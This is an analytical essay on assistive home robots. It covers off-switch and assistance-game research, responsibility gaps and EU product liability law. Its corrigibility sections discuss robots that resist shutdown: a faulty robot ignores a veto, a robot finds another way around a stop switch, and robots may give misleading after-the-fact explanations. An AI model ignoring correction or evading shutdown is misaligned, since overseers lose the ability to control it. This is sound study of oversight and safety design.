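A robot that only averaged over its candidate reward functions would throw the papers out, because the average, 0.6, is more than 0. Averaging is the right procedure when the robot can't learn anything more before it acts. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot with an off switch can learn more, because the person's decision to use the switch is new information about what they want. They proved that letting a person who judges perfectly decide is never worse than acting or switching off, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out good or bad.

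People make mistakes, though. If the resident gives the wrong answer at a rate e, whether or not they need the papers, deferring is worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 3 − 0.4 × e × 3 = 1.8 − 3e

At e = 0.1 this is 1.5. At e = 0.4 it is 0.6, the same as acting without asking. Above e = 0.4, the robot does better by its own estimate if it ignores the resident.

A single error rate is a simplification, since people probably make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also worked out the gain from deferring when the robot's beliefs about the action's value follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

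gain = σ² × (average rate at which the chance of approval rises with the action's value) − |μ| × (chance that the person overrules the robot's best guess)

The first term is large when the robot is unsure and the person's decisions reflect what they want. The second is the loss the robot would expect if the person overruled it at random.

A robot that is certain the papers are rubbish expects 3 from acting and 3 − 3e from asking, where e is the chance that the resident answers wrongly. It therefore never expects to gain by asking, and it expects to lose if the resident makes any mistakes. If the robot is wrong and the resident needs the papers, a veto would have prevented a loss of 3. The robot can't discover this from the calculation, which uses its own probabilities. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in a model where the person first communicates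 a preference and the robot estimates values from it. The robot never disables the switch if the person is fully rational, but if the person is fallible, it leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain.

Making every robot as uncertain as possible wouldn't work, because a robot with no idea what the resident wants can't pick a sensible action to propose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the loss from excessive uncertainty grows with the number of actions the robot has to choose from.

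They also give a case where deferring would be wrong. A self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler a big red off switch. They add that this doesn't apply to an adult with a physical disability, a distinction that matters for assistive robots. The resident with the weak arm knows as well as anyone whether they need the papers, but may hit the wrong button. If that happens 20% of the time, asking is worth 1.2 instead of 1.8. A better button would fix this. If the robot instead mistook the slips for bad judgement, it would start overruling someone whose judgement is fine.

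Deferring is also less useful when the person doesn't yet know what they like. Chan and colleagues tested a version of their assistive bandit in which the robot chose each round whether to pull an arm itself or let the person pull one. A robot trained to help a learner first tried arms for the person, then watched what the person chose, and then took over.

### When each knows something the other doesn't

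The resident may not know what the robot has seen. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) showed that in such cases a robot's best choice can be to act without asking, even when the person reasons perfectly.

In one example, an assistant has code for deleting files. Only the user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the code is the old or the new kind. All four combinations are equally likely.

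| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user should approve only on version 2.0, and the average payoff is 1. If the assistant runs old code immediately and asks only about new code, the average rises to 1.75, because old code can do little damage and the user knows that any code the assistant asks about is new.

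Garber and colleagues proved that if one side knows everything the other knows, that side can make the decision alone. The same holds if one side can pass on everything it has seen. A kitchen robot that shows the resident a picture of the papers therefore asks a better question than one that says "Shall I tidy up?" But in some games, giving the person some more information, or allowing limited communication, makes the robot defer less often under the best joint plan.

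### Orders a robot can't make sense of

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a robot that always obeys with one that treats each order as evidence about what the person wants and then does what seems best. If the second robot has the right model, it never does worse on average, and it does better if the person sometimes gives bad orders. As it learns, it comes to obey only the orders that are best for the person. Its advantage is eventually larger when the person makes more mistakes, but takes longer to appear because that person's orders are less reliable evidence.

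The results change when the robot's model lacks a feature the person cares about. In simulations, such a robot obeyed less often than it should have, and sometimes did worse than one that always obeyed. A robot whose model had irrelevant extra features obeyed more often than one with the correct model, and eventually did as well as possible.

A robot may disobey an order because its reward function lacks a feature. Suppose it can make tea cold, warm or boiling, and its only feature is temperature, to which it gives a positive or negative weight. A positive weight makes boiling tea best and a negative one makes cold tea best. No weight makes warm tea the single best option, so a resident who orders warm tea will never get it. Milli and colleagues proved more generally that a robot acting on an inferred reward function can follow an order only if some candidate reward function makes that order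 the best option. Extra features help because they add candidates, one of which might do so.

One proposal is to give the robot a trial period. The robot obeys its first ten orders, say, and after each one checks whether it would have chosen the same action if it had inferred a reward function from that order alone. A robot that keeps only the best-fitting reward function should nearly always pass this check if its features are right. If it often fails, it probably lacks a feature and should go on obeying. In simulation, a robot with a trial period did better than one without when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

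### An error in the robot's own program

The proofs in favour of deferring assume that the robot's beliefs about the person are correct. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objects that an off switch is meant for when something has gone wrong with the robot, possibly including those beliefs.

His robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one that is worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. The person knows which. One robot in ten has a sign error in its reward function that makes it score the −50 as +54. This robot scores the risky action at 2 or 54, both more than 1, so it takes that action whatever the person recommends. In 5% of all cases, the true result is therefore −50. Even if every other case earned 2, the average would be 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 50 = −0.6.

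Letting the person order a shutdown doesn't help, because the faulty robot expects to gain by carrying on. It is uncertain what the person wants, as the theory recommends, but neither possibility it considers gives it a reason to stop. If the designers instead build the robot to stop whenever told, the person can recommend the safe action and order a shutdown if the robot does anything else. A working robot then earns 1 and a faulty one 0, for an average of 0.9.

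This works only while the robot can't get around the shutdown. If the faulty robot has another way to reach the outcome it scores at 54, it will use it. Rewarding the robot for shutting down isn't reliable either. A large reward makes even a working robot shut down. If the reward exactly matches what the robot would lose by shutting down, trivial differences in what it would lose by avoiding the switch decide whether it shuts down.

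Carey also found a gap in the trial period. Suppose a robot's program has a single action, "clear the glass", that covers both moving a glass to the counter and emptying it into the sink. Every evening during the trial, the resident orders the robot to move the glass to the counter, and the robot predicts each order perfectly. Once the trial is over, it empties the glass into the sink, because its program doesn't distinguish between the two.

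He recommends a small, simple shutdown module that programmers can check thoroughly and that works even if the rest of the program is wrong. In a home, this could be a switch that cuts power to the arm. The resident would have to be able to reach it, so someone with a weak arm may need it on a wristband or a wheelchair.

### What a question costs

These calculations treat the person's answer as free. Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, examine this assumption along with two others, that the person is rational and that the game lasts one round. (Over several rounds, a robot that has been switched off loses the chance to learn and to help later, which gives it a reason to avoid the switch.) If answering costs the resident c, asking about the papers beats throwing them out only when

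c < 1.2 − 3e

For someone who tires easily, or who spells out each answer with a slow communication device, c may be large. Tiredness probably raises e as well. If the resident's error rate rises from 5% in the morning to 25% in the evening, the largest c at which asking is still worthwhile falls from 1.05 to 0.45. The robot should not necessarily act on its own more often in the evening, though, because someone that tired may also be unable to undo what it does.

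Often the robot should leave things as they are without asking. Suppose clearing a glass is worth 0.1 to the resident, but there is a 1% chance that it holds medicine, and losing the medicine would be worth −20. Clearing the glass is then worth 0.99 × 0.1 − 0.01 × 20 = −0.101. Asking first is worth at most 0.099, before counting the effort of answering. Leaving the glass does almost no harm, so the robot should usually do that and save its questions for more important decisions.

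How long an answer stays useful also affects whether a robot should ask. In the kitchen with the glass on the top shelf, bringing either vessel was worth 1 on average. A correct answer about which one the resident prefers raises this to 1.5, because the robot then brings plastic if the glass is worth 0 and glass if it is worth 2. That gain of 0.5 recurs every morning, so it adds up to about 15 over a month. The answer to "Is there medicine in this glass?" is useful for one evening. A question about a standing rule, such as whether to leave every glass that isn't empty, could replace dozens of such questions, and the resident can answer it at a convenient time.

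A robot can also make its questions easier to answer by offering a few suggestions, as Aliasghari and Nejat's system does, because picking one takes less effort than explaining. Being consulted can have benefits for users, since some users of feeding robots wanted to keep control even when it meant more work.

### Corrections and signals

Until recently, assistance games were too hard to solve outside tiny examples, because a robot has to plan for every way its beliefs might change and the computation grows very quickly. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, built an assistant for the video game Minecraft that helps a player build a house without seeing the player's plan, which could be any of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ houses. A neural network predicts that plan and the player's next moves, and the assistant searches ahead through the likely results of its own actions.

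An assistant trained with a standard learning algorithm did badly at this. Its early guesses were mostly wrong and lost points, so it learned to do almost nothing. Rewarding it only for its own correct blocks made it slightly more active, but Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous, because such an assistant may earn more reward by stopping the person from doing the work.

Real players had to place or break significantly fewer blocks when the new assistant helped them. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. The assistant also learned from corrections. When it had built the walls too high and the player broke a block or two, it removed the rest of the extra row.

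That way of telling an assistant something takes little effort, but it works because a misplaced block is easy to remove. The assistant didn't ask questions in words. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that assistance games would encourage chatbots to do so, because a clarifying question can improve the whole conversation, whereas current training mostly rewards single replies. They leave this for future work.

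A person's actions can also serve as an answer if the robot reads them as deliberate signals. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) uses an example in which a person and a robot each add one block to a stack of two. The person wants either a "wide" shape, with both new blocks at the side, or a "tall" one, with one at the side and one on top.

Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) assumes the person acts as if alone. Under that assumption, someone who wants the wide shape always starts at the side, and someone who wants the tall shape starts there half the time, so a block at the side only doubles the odds of wide. If the robot begins with a belief b in the wide shape, its new belief is 2b/(1 + b), which is below one half whenever b is less than a third. In that case, the robot puts its own block on top and completes the tall shape. If the person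 starts on top instead, the robot adds a block at the side and again completes the tall shape. A person who wants the wide shape therefore cannot get it, wherever they place the first block.

The proposed robot is designed on the assumption that the person knows how it will interpret their actions. Someone who wants the tall shape can start by placing a block on top without any disadvantage, so placing one at the side can clearly signal the wide shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac proved that this kind of reasoning lets the robot identify the goal in one step in every game where each goal has its own signal and signalling has no disadvantage.

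A robot that reads actions as signals can go wrong when the person isn't signalling. Suppose 20% of people want the wide shape, the rest want the tall one, and everyone acts as if alone. The ordinary robot always builds the tall shape and is right 80% of the time. The signal-reading robot is right for everyone who wants wide but only half of those who want tall, so it is right 60% of the time. If everyone signals, the signal-reading robot is always right, while the ordinary robot is still right 80% of the time. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) proves a related general result for all games with a shared reward. A robot that takes actions literally does better with a person who teaches than a robot that interprets them as teaching does with a person who doesn't teach.

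Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that a robot that responds strongly to people's actions gives them more control in any case. This helps a resident who has learned what their actions signal to the robot. But a visitor, or a resident whose weak arm limits where they can put the block, would send signals they didn't intend, so a spoken question is probably safer for them.

### Norms for a role

Assistance games still aim to satisfy one person's preferences. Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that an AI system should instead follow norms suited to its role, which the people affected should negotiate and agree on. They accept that a learned reward function can be adequate for a narrow task such as buying groceries, where people readily trade quality against cost. But preferences change over time and differ between situations, so a general-purpose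 assistant needs another standard for deciding which to serve.

Their standard is what a good assistant would do. A good assistant doesn't assume that a preference from one situation carries over to another. When a choice is hard, it helps the person make an informed decision rather than deciding for them. It lets people's values change but doesn't manipulate them, and it may refuse to harm others. The assistant still has to learn what each user likes, but this is separate from learning how to help. On this view, the kitchen robot can use a log of mornings to learn which cup to bring, but shouldn't use it to decide whether to report the resident's drinking to their family.

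*Utility Functions for Human/Robot Interaction* (Yun, Oren and Croitoru, 2022) gives another reason not to rely on scoring outcomes. If a child in the water counts as −0.2 and a rescued child as +0.5, a robot nanny can score 0.3 by pushing a child into a lake and pulling them out. Averaging the scores over time doesn't solve this, because one rescue averages 0.15 and so does a rescue followed by a push and a second rescue. Yun and colleagues devised a score that counts blame and ranks the second sequence lower, but none of the scoring rules they examined had every property they wanted. A robot that followed a carer's norms would not need a score to rule out the push.

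Fixed rules can also run into unforeseen cases. A rule against entering the bathroom while the resident is inside is usually a good one, but not if the resident falls there. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that norms are hard to specify in advance because an autonomous system might meet so many situations. They conclude that such systems will need some ability to reason about norms, perhaps by combining machine learning with formal logics of duty and argument. But a robot that reasons about its norms can reason badly, which makes its behavior somewhat unpredictable again.

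Rules also depend on what the robot can perceive. "Never pour away a liquid you can't identify" fails if the robot mistakes medicine for water. "Never empty a glass that still has something in it" would have saved the dissolved tablet, though it would also leave some milk to go sour. The second rule is cruder, but it requires less judgement from the robot, and the resident can know it beforehand. They can leave dissolved medicine on the table and rely on it staying there, which they couldn't do if the robot acted on a neural network's estimate of their preferences.

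Fixed priorities can also limit the influence of learned preferences. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes five separate scores, for deferring to people, keeping the off switch accessible, telling the truth, limiting side effects, and doing the task. The scores are weighted so that no amount of success at the task can make up for a violation of the others. The paper proves a limit on the probability of a violation even when the robot has learned each score with some error. The proof covers small measurement errors, but a reversed sign of the kind Carey describes is a large error, so the robot would still need a stop switch that doesn't depend on any of the scores.

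## Who is morally responsible for what a learning robot does

Suppose the robot pours the resident's dissolved tablet down the sink, so the resident misses a dose and spends a night in hospital. The family asks who is responsible. The designers reply that nobody told the robot to empty that glass, and that it learned to clear up by watching the resident. Whether this is a good reply depends on what the family means by "responsible".

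### Causing, deserving blame, answering and paying

Lauwaert and Oimann, in *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), imagine a scientist carrying a glass tube of poison through a laboratory. A fly gets in her eye, she stumbles, and the spill kills several colleagues. She caused the deaths, but few people would condemn her. If she had dropped the tube on purpose, others could rightly blame or punish her. Her job also gives her duties, such as checking the tubes for cracks, whether or not anything goes wrong.

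Someone can owe an explanation without deserving blame. In *AI and Responsibility* (2024), Kiener discusses the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Nobody should blame him, but it would be callous of him to dismiss it as bad luck that had nothing to do with him. The child's parents can demand that he explain what happened, say what care he took and acknowledge his part in it. Kiener proposes that people are answerable for a harm if they caused it and already had an obligation to guard against that type of harm, even if they can prove they took enough care to escape blame. Most philosophers don't recognize this faultless kind of responsibility, and Kiener defends it only as the best explanation of what the driver owes.

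Who should compensate an injured person is a separate question from who is morally responsible for the injury. An insurer can pay the hospital bill without having done anything wrong, and the law sometimes makes people pay for harm they caused even though they were careful.

| Kind of responsibility | What it requires | Who has it when the robot pours away the medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Causing the harm | Having contributed to it | The robot, its designers, the seller and the resident who left the glass out |
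| Deserving blame | Fault, such as malice or carelessness | The designers, if reasonable care includes asking what people keep in glasses |
| Being answerable | Having contributed to the harm and had a duty to guard against it | The designers and the seller, whether or not they were careless |
| Owing compensation | A duty to make good the loss | Whoever the law, a contract or an insurance policy makes pay |

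People who call an action unaccountable often mean that nobody deserves blame for it. Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, describes a better example of this than the medicine accident, which was foreseeable. A care home uses robots that help residents stand up and adapt their pressure and speed to each person's preferences. When a resident called Tom expresses his preferences in an unusual way while a lawnmower is running outside, the two together cause the robot to pull so hard that it wrenches his shoulders and wrists. The makers had worked with gerontologists and physical therapists, and nobody was obviously at fault.

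Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that having nobody to blame is only one of at least four gaps, which have different causes, some technical and some organizational. There would be a gap in *culpability* if nobody deserved blame for Tom's accident, and in *moral accountability* if nobody involved could explain why the robot pulled so hard. If a local council ran the home and couldn't justify its choice of robot to the public, there would be a gap in *public accountability*. There would have been a gap in *active responsibility* before the accident if designers and staff didn't see preventing it as their job. Better records might close the accountability gaps even if they didn't identify anyone to blame.

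### Matthias's argument

The term "responsibility gap" comes from Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004). The argument has four steps:

1. It is just to hold people responsible only if they knew the relevant facts and had control over what happened.
2. The makers and users of a learning machine can't predict or control everything it does.
3. The machine itself can't be responsible.
4. For some of what it does, therefore, nobody is responsible.

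Matthias explains step 2 by comparing learning machines with ordinary ones. An ordinary machine's manual transfers control from the maker to the user by specifying what the machine will do. Even a candle has an unwritten manual. People who burn their house down while using a candle properly are responsible for the fire, but the maker is responsible if the candle explodes. A learning machine changes its own rules during use, so no manual can list everything it will do.

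Matthias describes an elevator that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor. He also describes a robot dog that learns that galloping saves its battery, then runs into a small child. A machine that learns by trial and error has to make some errors, so its maker must permit them.

AI Futures' *AI and Moral Responsibility* objects that nobody complained of a responsibility gap when automatic elevators replaced those run by human operators. Accountability shifted to other people. But automatic elevators followed fixed instructions, so their makers could still predict what they would do. The example shows that replacing a human operator needn't create a gap, but it doesn't rule out a gap when the machine learns.

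### What the makers knew and controlled

Step 1 is plausible for blame but much less so for answerability. The lorry driver couldn't foresee or prevent the child's death, but he still owes the parents an answer. Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, so his conclusion is broader than his first premise supports.

Step 2 depends on what the makers have to know to be at fault. If a clearing robot makes one mistake a year, 10,000 such robots make about 27 mistakes a day. The makers can't say which kitchens the mistakes will happen in, but they can be almost certain that there will be some. Matthias dismisses such knowledge in a footnote, arguing that a statistic about elevators in general is no guarantee about a particular elevator. But people can be at fault without knowing exactly what will happen, as drunk drivers are when they don't know whom they will hit, or whether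 they will hit anyone.

*Responsibility Gaps and Technology* (Oimann and Tollon, 2025) summarizes a similar point about control by the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich. A military commander may not control a particular harm that an autonomous weapon causes, but does control the risk of it. The kitchen robot's makers control the risk by choosing its features, what it may do without asking, and whether it keeps learning after the sale. A rule against emptying half-full glasses would have worked even if no one could predict anything about that evening.

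Matthias argues that society can't do without learning machines, because simpler machines can't explore planets, control traffic or diagnose disease. Clearing glasses is much less important than those tasks. He also concedes that a maker may be responsible for selling a dangerous elevator without a proper warning. He treats this as a separate point, but it undermines much of his argument, because it bases responsibility on an earlier decision that the maker did understand and control.

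Makers can also reduce their own ignorance. *Learning robots interacting with humans* proposes a programme of research into how people can anticipate and cope with the harmful errors of learning robots. A company that skips such research can't claim that nobody could have known what it would have learned.

These replies leave few cases without anyone to blame, but they don't rule such cases out. Tom's robot may have passed every sensible test.

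### Releasing a robot that will surprise people

Anyone who sells a learning robot knows that it will sometimes do something unexpected. If knowing this were enough for blame, the makers would be to blame for Tom's injury even if their robots had prevented a hundred falls for each person they hurt.

Porter avoids this by asking separately whether a harm is *attributable* to someone, meaning that others can ask them to justify it, and whether they deserve blame. In Porter's view, a harm is attributable to everyone who took part in deciding to delegate the task to the robot. In the care home, that means the manager who put it to work, the regulators who approved it and the engineers who set its limits. Together they started the task, put the robot in a person's place and authorized it to act, so what it does counts as done in their name, whether or not they foresaw it.

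Blame depends on how and why they made the decision. Carelessness is enough for blame, but on Porter's account careful people can deserve it too. To avoid blame, they must have considered whether the risk was fair as well as how large it was, and the robot must have served a purpose that justified the risk. The care home would probably avoid blame, because the residents who bear the risk also get the benefit, and staff no longer have to do exhausting lifting. A company that let its robots experiment in people's kitchens mainly to collect training data would probably deserve blame.

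The standard is demanding. In another of Porter's cases, Jacinta rides to the supermarket in a self-driving car, which hits a child. Porter holds her partly to blame if she only wanted to enjoy her new toy, even if she wasn't careless. But people drive ordinary cars for equally trivial reasons, and we don't usually blame them for accidents they couldn't avoid. Porter replies that delegating to a machine creates new kinds of risk, including harms that a human driver would not have caused. That seems a better reason for expecting more from engineers and regulators than for blaming a passenger.

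Gong (2025) proposes a simpler test for when nobody seems responsible. Responsibility should go mainly to people who voluntarily did something that put the situation out of control and expected to benefit personally. This fits a company that sells learning robots for profit. Unfortunately, it may also fit a resident who switches one on to get help with the washing-up. The resident's responsibility then depends largely on whether they acted voluntarily, because someone who can't manage without help has little choice. Gong claims that every responsibility gap contains at least one person who meets both conditions. A charity that gave away robots might be an exception, if nobody expected to gain personally.

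### Blaming the robot

Matthias says little in support of step 3. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued for it in *Killer Robots* (2007), a paper on autonomous weapons. As Oimann and Tollon report, Sparrow thinks a machine could be responsible only if it had inner states as complex as a person's and could express them in ways that made moral demands on us. Lauwaert and Oimann add that blaming something is pointless if blame can't affect it. The capacity to suffer isn't enough, since dogs feel pain and we don't hold them responsible for knocking over a vase. Lauwaert and Oimann leave open whether this practice could change, as many moral practices have. *Responsibility gaps and the reactive attitudes* (2023) defends a detached attitude towards AI systems and concludes that these systems don't undermine our practices of holding people responsible.

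*Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2021) reports two experiments, with 200 people each, in which participants blamed an AI system about as much as a human. Both experiments used real bail cases from Florida. In one, an AI system or a human advised on whether to grant bail, and in the other, the AI system or human made the decision. Participants rated the AI system and the human as equally the cause of the outcome and expected both to justify what they had done. But they gave the human more of the duty to protect defendants' rights and prevent further offences.

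Lima and colleagues also describe two earlier experiments with robots. In one, people blamed a robot more than a human for not taking the action that would have done the most good overall. In the other, people blamed robots and humans about equally when the robot was autonomous and the main cause of the harm.

None of this shows who deserves blame, and reading about a stranger's bail hearing is very different from being hurt by a robot at home. But it suggests that a family might direct some of its anger at the robot, which would help a maker who wanted to avoid questions.

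### Whether a gap would matter

If nobody deserves blame for Tom's injury, there is a gap in responsibility. Sparrow thought such a gap was serious enough to justify a ban on autonomous weapons. The case for banning a lifting robot is much weaker, because residents sometimes get hurt even when a careful nurse helps them up.

The philosopher Peter Königs accepts that responsibility gaps may arise, but only when nobody has been careless or malicious, and he doesn't think they are much of a problem. Makers would still deserve blame for carelessness, so they would have a reason to be careful. According to *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI* (Gogoshin, 2024), Königs also points out that the law can justify sanctions by their future effects, without assuming that anyone deserves to suffer.

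Champagne, in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”* (2025), replies that an unproblematic responsibility gap makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers nobody. On this view, holding people responsible deters harm, so being unable to do so must be bad. The argument is partly about words, and it shows that the term "responsibility gap" implies something bad, but not that society loses much when an accident really was nobody's fault.

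Champagne also argues that Königs underestimates autonomy. Makers can't foresee or limit what a truly autonomous robot does, because it makes its own choices. But he adds that if the maker had any input into a particular act, the robot wasn't truly autonomous. By this standard, a robot that learns preferences isn't autonomous, because its makers chose its features, its behavioural model and the actions available to it. Königs's view therefore fits household robots better. Champagne's practical advice that any pressure on makers has to come before they release a robot is still useful. He and Ryan Tonkens had earlier proposed one way to do this, which is for someone to accept blame in advance for what the robot does.

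In 2016 John Danaher warned of a *retribution gap*. People want somebody to punish, and may lose trust in the law if machines cause harm for which nobody deserves punishment. But in a 2022 paper on tragic choices, he argued that some responsibility gaps are welcome. When every option wrongs someone, leaving the choice to a machine can spare a person the burden of having made it. A carer deciding whether to lock the front door at night, against the wishes of a confused resident, might be glad of that relief. But the resident would lose the person who could be asked to explain or change the decision. Most of what a kitchen robot does doesn't involve tragic choices of this kind.

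Gogoshin doubts that blame is worth protecting, citing evidence that it does harm. Gogoshin thinks we should care about the good behaviour that blame is supposed to encourage, and about the people and agendas behind AI systems. Daniel Tigard denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. Tigard argues that responsibility includes demanding answers as well as blaming, and that these practices are flexible enough to be adapted to new machines.

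Oimann and Tollon explain why the debate has made so little progress. Sparrow, Danaher and Himmelreich start from what makes a person responsible, such as having control, and infer when others may hold that person responsible. Tigard and Mark Coeckelbergh start from how people actually hold one another responsible. Oimann and Tollon found nobody who started from these practices and believed in a responsibility gap. They call much of the debate "old wine in new bottles", because philosophers have disagreed about these starting points since the 1960s. If they are right, learning more about robots won't settle whether gaps exist. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) argues that the concept is defective and proposes replacing it with two others, epistemic responsibility gaps and control misalignments. Whichever view is right, Tom can still reasonably ask the care home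 and the makers what happened.

### "It learned that from you"

Unlike the makers of a product that doesn't learn, the makers of a robot that learns preferences can say in their defence that it got its behaviour from the person it was watching. They could cite Matthias, who writes that the programmer of a learning machine transfers part of the control over it to its environment, which includes its users.

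The defence is partly true. If the resident had never cleared away a glass, the robot might not have emptied this one. And a resident who deliberately trained the robot to throw away a neighbour's letters would be as much to blame as if they had asked a person to do it.

But the resident wasn't teaching the robot just because it was watching. They took glasses to the sink because they had finished with them. On Kiener's account, people who contribute to a harm are answerable only if they had an obligation to guard against it, and people have no general duty to consider what a machine might infer from how they do their chores. The maker also hasn't passed control to the resident, as it could by supplying a manual, because nobody could tell the resident what the robot would do after watching them.

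If the makers aren't responsible because they couldn't know or control what the robot would learn, the resident isn't responsible either. The resident has an even stronger excuse, because the makers could at least inspect the features and run trials, while the resident may not have known that the robot had ignored what was in the glass.

The biggest problem with the defence is that the resident's behaviour alone doesn't determine what the robot learns. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that the log fits any reward function until someone adds assumptions about how the resident plans. The makers supplied the features and the behavioural model that turned the resident's record of cleared glasses into a tendency to clear any glass that had stood untouched for a while. That step introduced the mistake, since the resident had never poured away medicine.

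The defence is least fair when behaviour reflects an impairment. Suppose the arm that learned to tilt coffee cups later scalded somebody. Its maker could truthfully say that it had copied the user. But the controls gave the user no way to keep the cups level, and by Matthias's first premise we can't justly hold people responsible for what they couldn't control. The same goes for a tremor, or a habit someone formed because a shelf was out of reach. Disabled people would therefore be especially exposed to this defence.

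The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. A car's crumple zone protects the people inside, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the expense of the nearest human. Elish's examples are mainly operators, such as airline pilots. The remote operators of today's home robots could end up in the same position. Saying "It learned that from you" would also shift blame to the people a robot serves, who may be the ones it hurt. Tech Policy Press' *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability* criticizes AI companies for similarly leaving users responsible for how they use chatbots.

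The makers would have a better case if the resident had taught the robot on purpose, seen in plain words what it had concluded, and been able to change that conclusion easily. For example, if the robot had asked whether it should empty any glass left standing for ten minutes, and the resident had said yes, the resident would share responsibility for the lost medicine.

Sharing responsibility wouldn't release the makers from having to answer. In one of Kiener's examples, Carol's software mistakes a brief gap in the fog for a clear road and speeds up a self-driving car. Dan, the car's owner, has fitted tyres that save fuel but grip poorly in the wet. The car crashes, which neither the software nor the tyres would have caused alone. Kiener holds that Carol and Dan are both answerable for the whole accident, and that neither is excused by the other's contribution. The size of their contributions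 may affect how strong their obligation to answer is.

### A robot's account of itself

Some robots can now explain what they do. *On Robots with Reasoning Capabilities and Human-like Appearance and Behaviour*, by Salvini, Pattinson and colleagues, discusses robots that can answer questions such as "why did you just do that?" In one scenario, someone finds an older person unconscious at home, with a care robot behaving erratically and no human witness, so the robot's explanation could be valuable.

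A robot's later explanation of an action may not match the process that led to it. If asked about the medicine, the kitchen robot might say that the glass looked finished with, which would sound plausible even if it wasn't the real reason. Salvini and colleagues worry that judges and investigators will trust such statements too readily. Checking them takes an expert, and sometimes help from the manufacturer, which may be a party to the dispute. A manufacturer can also design a system to serve its own interests. For instance, a car maker could set a drowsiness alarm to go off at the slightest sign of tiredness, so that the record tends to count against the driver.

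One recommendation is to treat a robot's account as one piece of evidence, much as air accident investigators treat a flight recorder. The public seems to want such evidence. In a survey about an unoccupied self-driving car that hits a girl with nobody else present, 73% of respondents expected a ban on driving software that couldn't recall what had happened.

A robot wouldn't be answerable for a harm even if it gave a completely accurate account of what happened. Kiener distinguishes a person who answers for a harm from an eyewitness who gives a detached report of it. Answering involves saying what seemed good about the action, acknowledging one's part in the harm, and assuring the people affected that one takes their rights seriously. A robot can produce the words of an apology, but its makers decide whether anything changes as a result. Someone from the company could use the robot's log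 to explain at the hospital what went wrong. If the log showed that the robot had emptied the glass because the resident usually cleared up at that hour, the company's representative would still have to explain why the company had let the robot act on a habit without checking what was in the glass.

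## Who is liable under product liability law

Someone hurt by a robot may have a right to compensation even if nobody deserves blame. Under *strict liability*, the maker of a defective product pays for the harm the defect causes, however careful the maker was. The European Union has had such rules since 1985 and is now replacing them with *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024). The new Directive covers software as well as physical goods and treats companies that develop AI systems as manufacturers.

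Suppose the plastic cup is in the dishwasher when the resident asks for a drink. The kitchen robot has seen the resident use the glass on some mornings, so it brings the glass. The resident's weak hand can't hold it, and the glass smashes and cuts them deeply. To win compensation from the robot's maker, the resident has to prove that the robot was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage. The maker can avoid paying by proving one of a short list of defences.

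### Which robots the new law covers

The Directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original text said "after 9 December", while the 1985 rules continue to apply to products from before 9 December, so neither law would have covered a robot first sold on 9 December. An official correction of 7 May 2026 closed this gap. *Liability for defective products* (2024), the European Parliament's summary of the Directive, gives the old date.

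A robot sold before the new rules apply might still come under them because of what it learns. Under recital 40 of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), a product counts as newly supplied when continuous learning substantially modifies it. Recitals explain the directive's articles and guide courts without binding them. Unless safety law sets another threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the maker did not foresee in its initial risk assessment, and also creates or increases a hazard. A tidying robot that taught itself to lift its owner out of bed might meet this test, but one that learned to bring a different cup almost certainly would not.

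A directive takes effect through national laws, which all 27 member states must have in force by 9 December 2026. *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a late-summer survey by the law firm Reed Smith, found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve states had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and five had shown no public progress. Germany published its new act on 27 October. Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) reports that Austria still had no government bill before parliament on 4 December. In Sweden, a parliamentary committee backed an act that would take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Sveriges riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026).

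These delays matter because an injured person generally can't rely on a directive against a private company. In a country without the new law, a court would apply the existing national rules and interpret them in line with the Directive as far as it could. Suppose the resident lives in Germany and bought the robot there in January 2027.

### The safety people are entitled to expect

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Bringing the wrong cup is not a defect in itself, because under Recital 30 the test is the safety that the public at large may expect, rather than the product's fitness for use or what this particular resident hoped for.

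The maker can reply that the glass was clean and undamaged, that the resident owned it and sometimes chose it, and that people hand each other glasses all day. The maker can also argue that nobody expects a robot to prevent every breakage.

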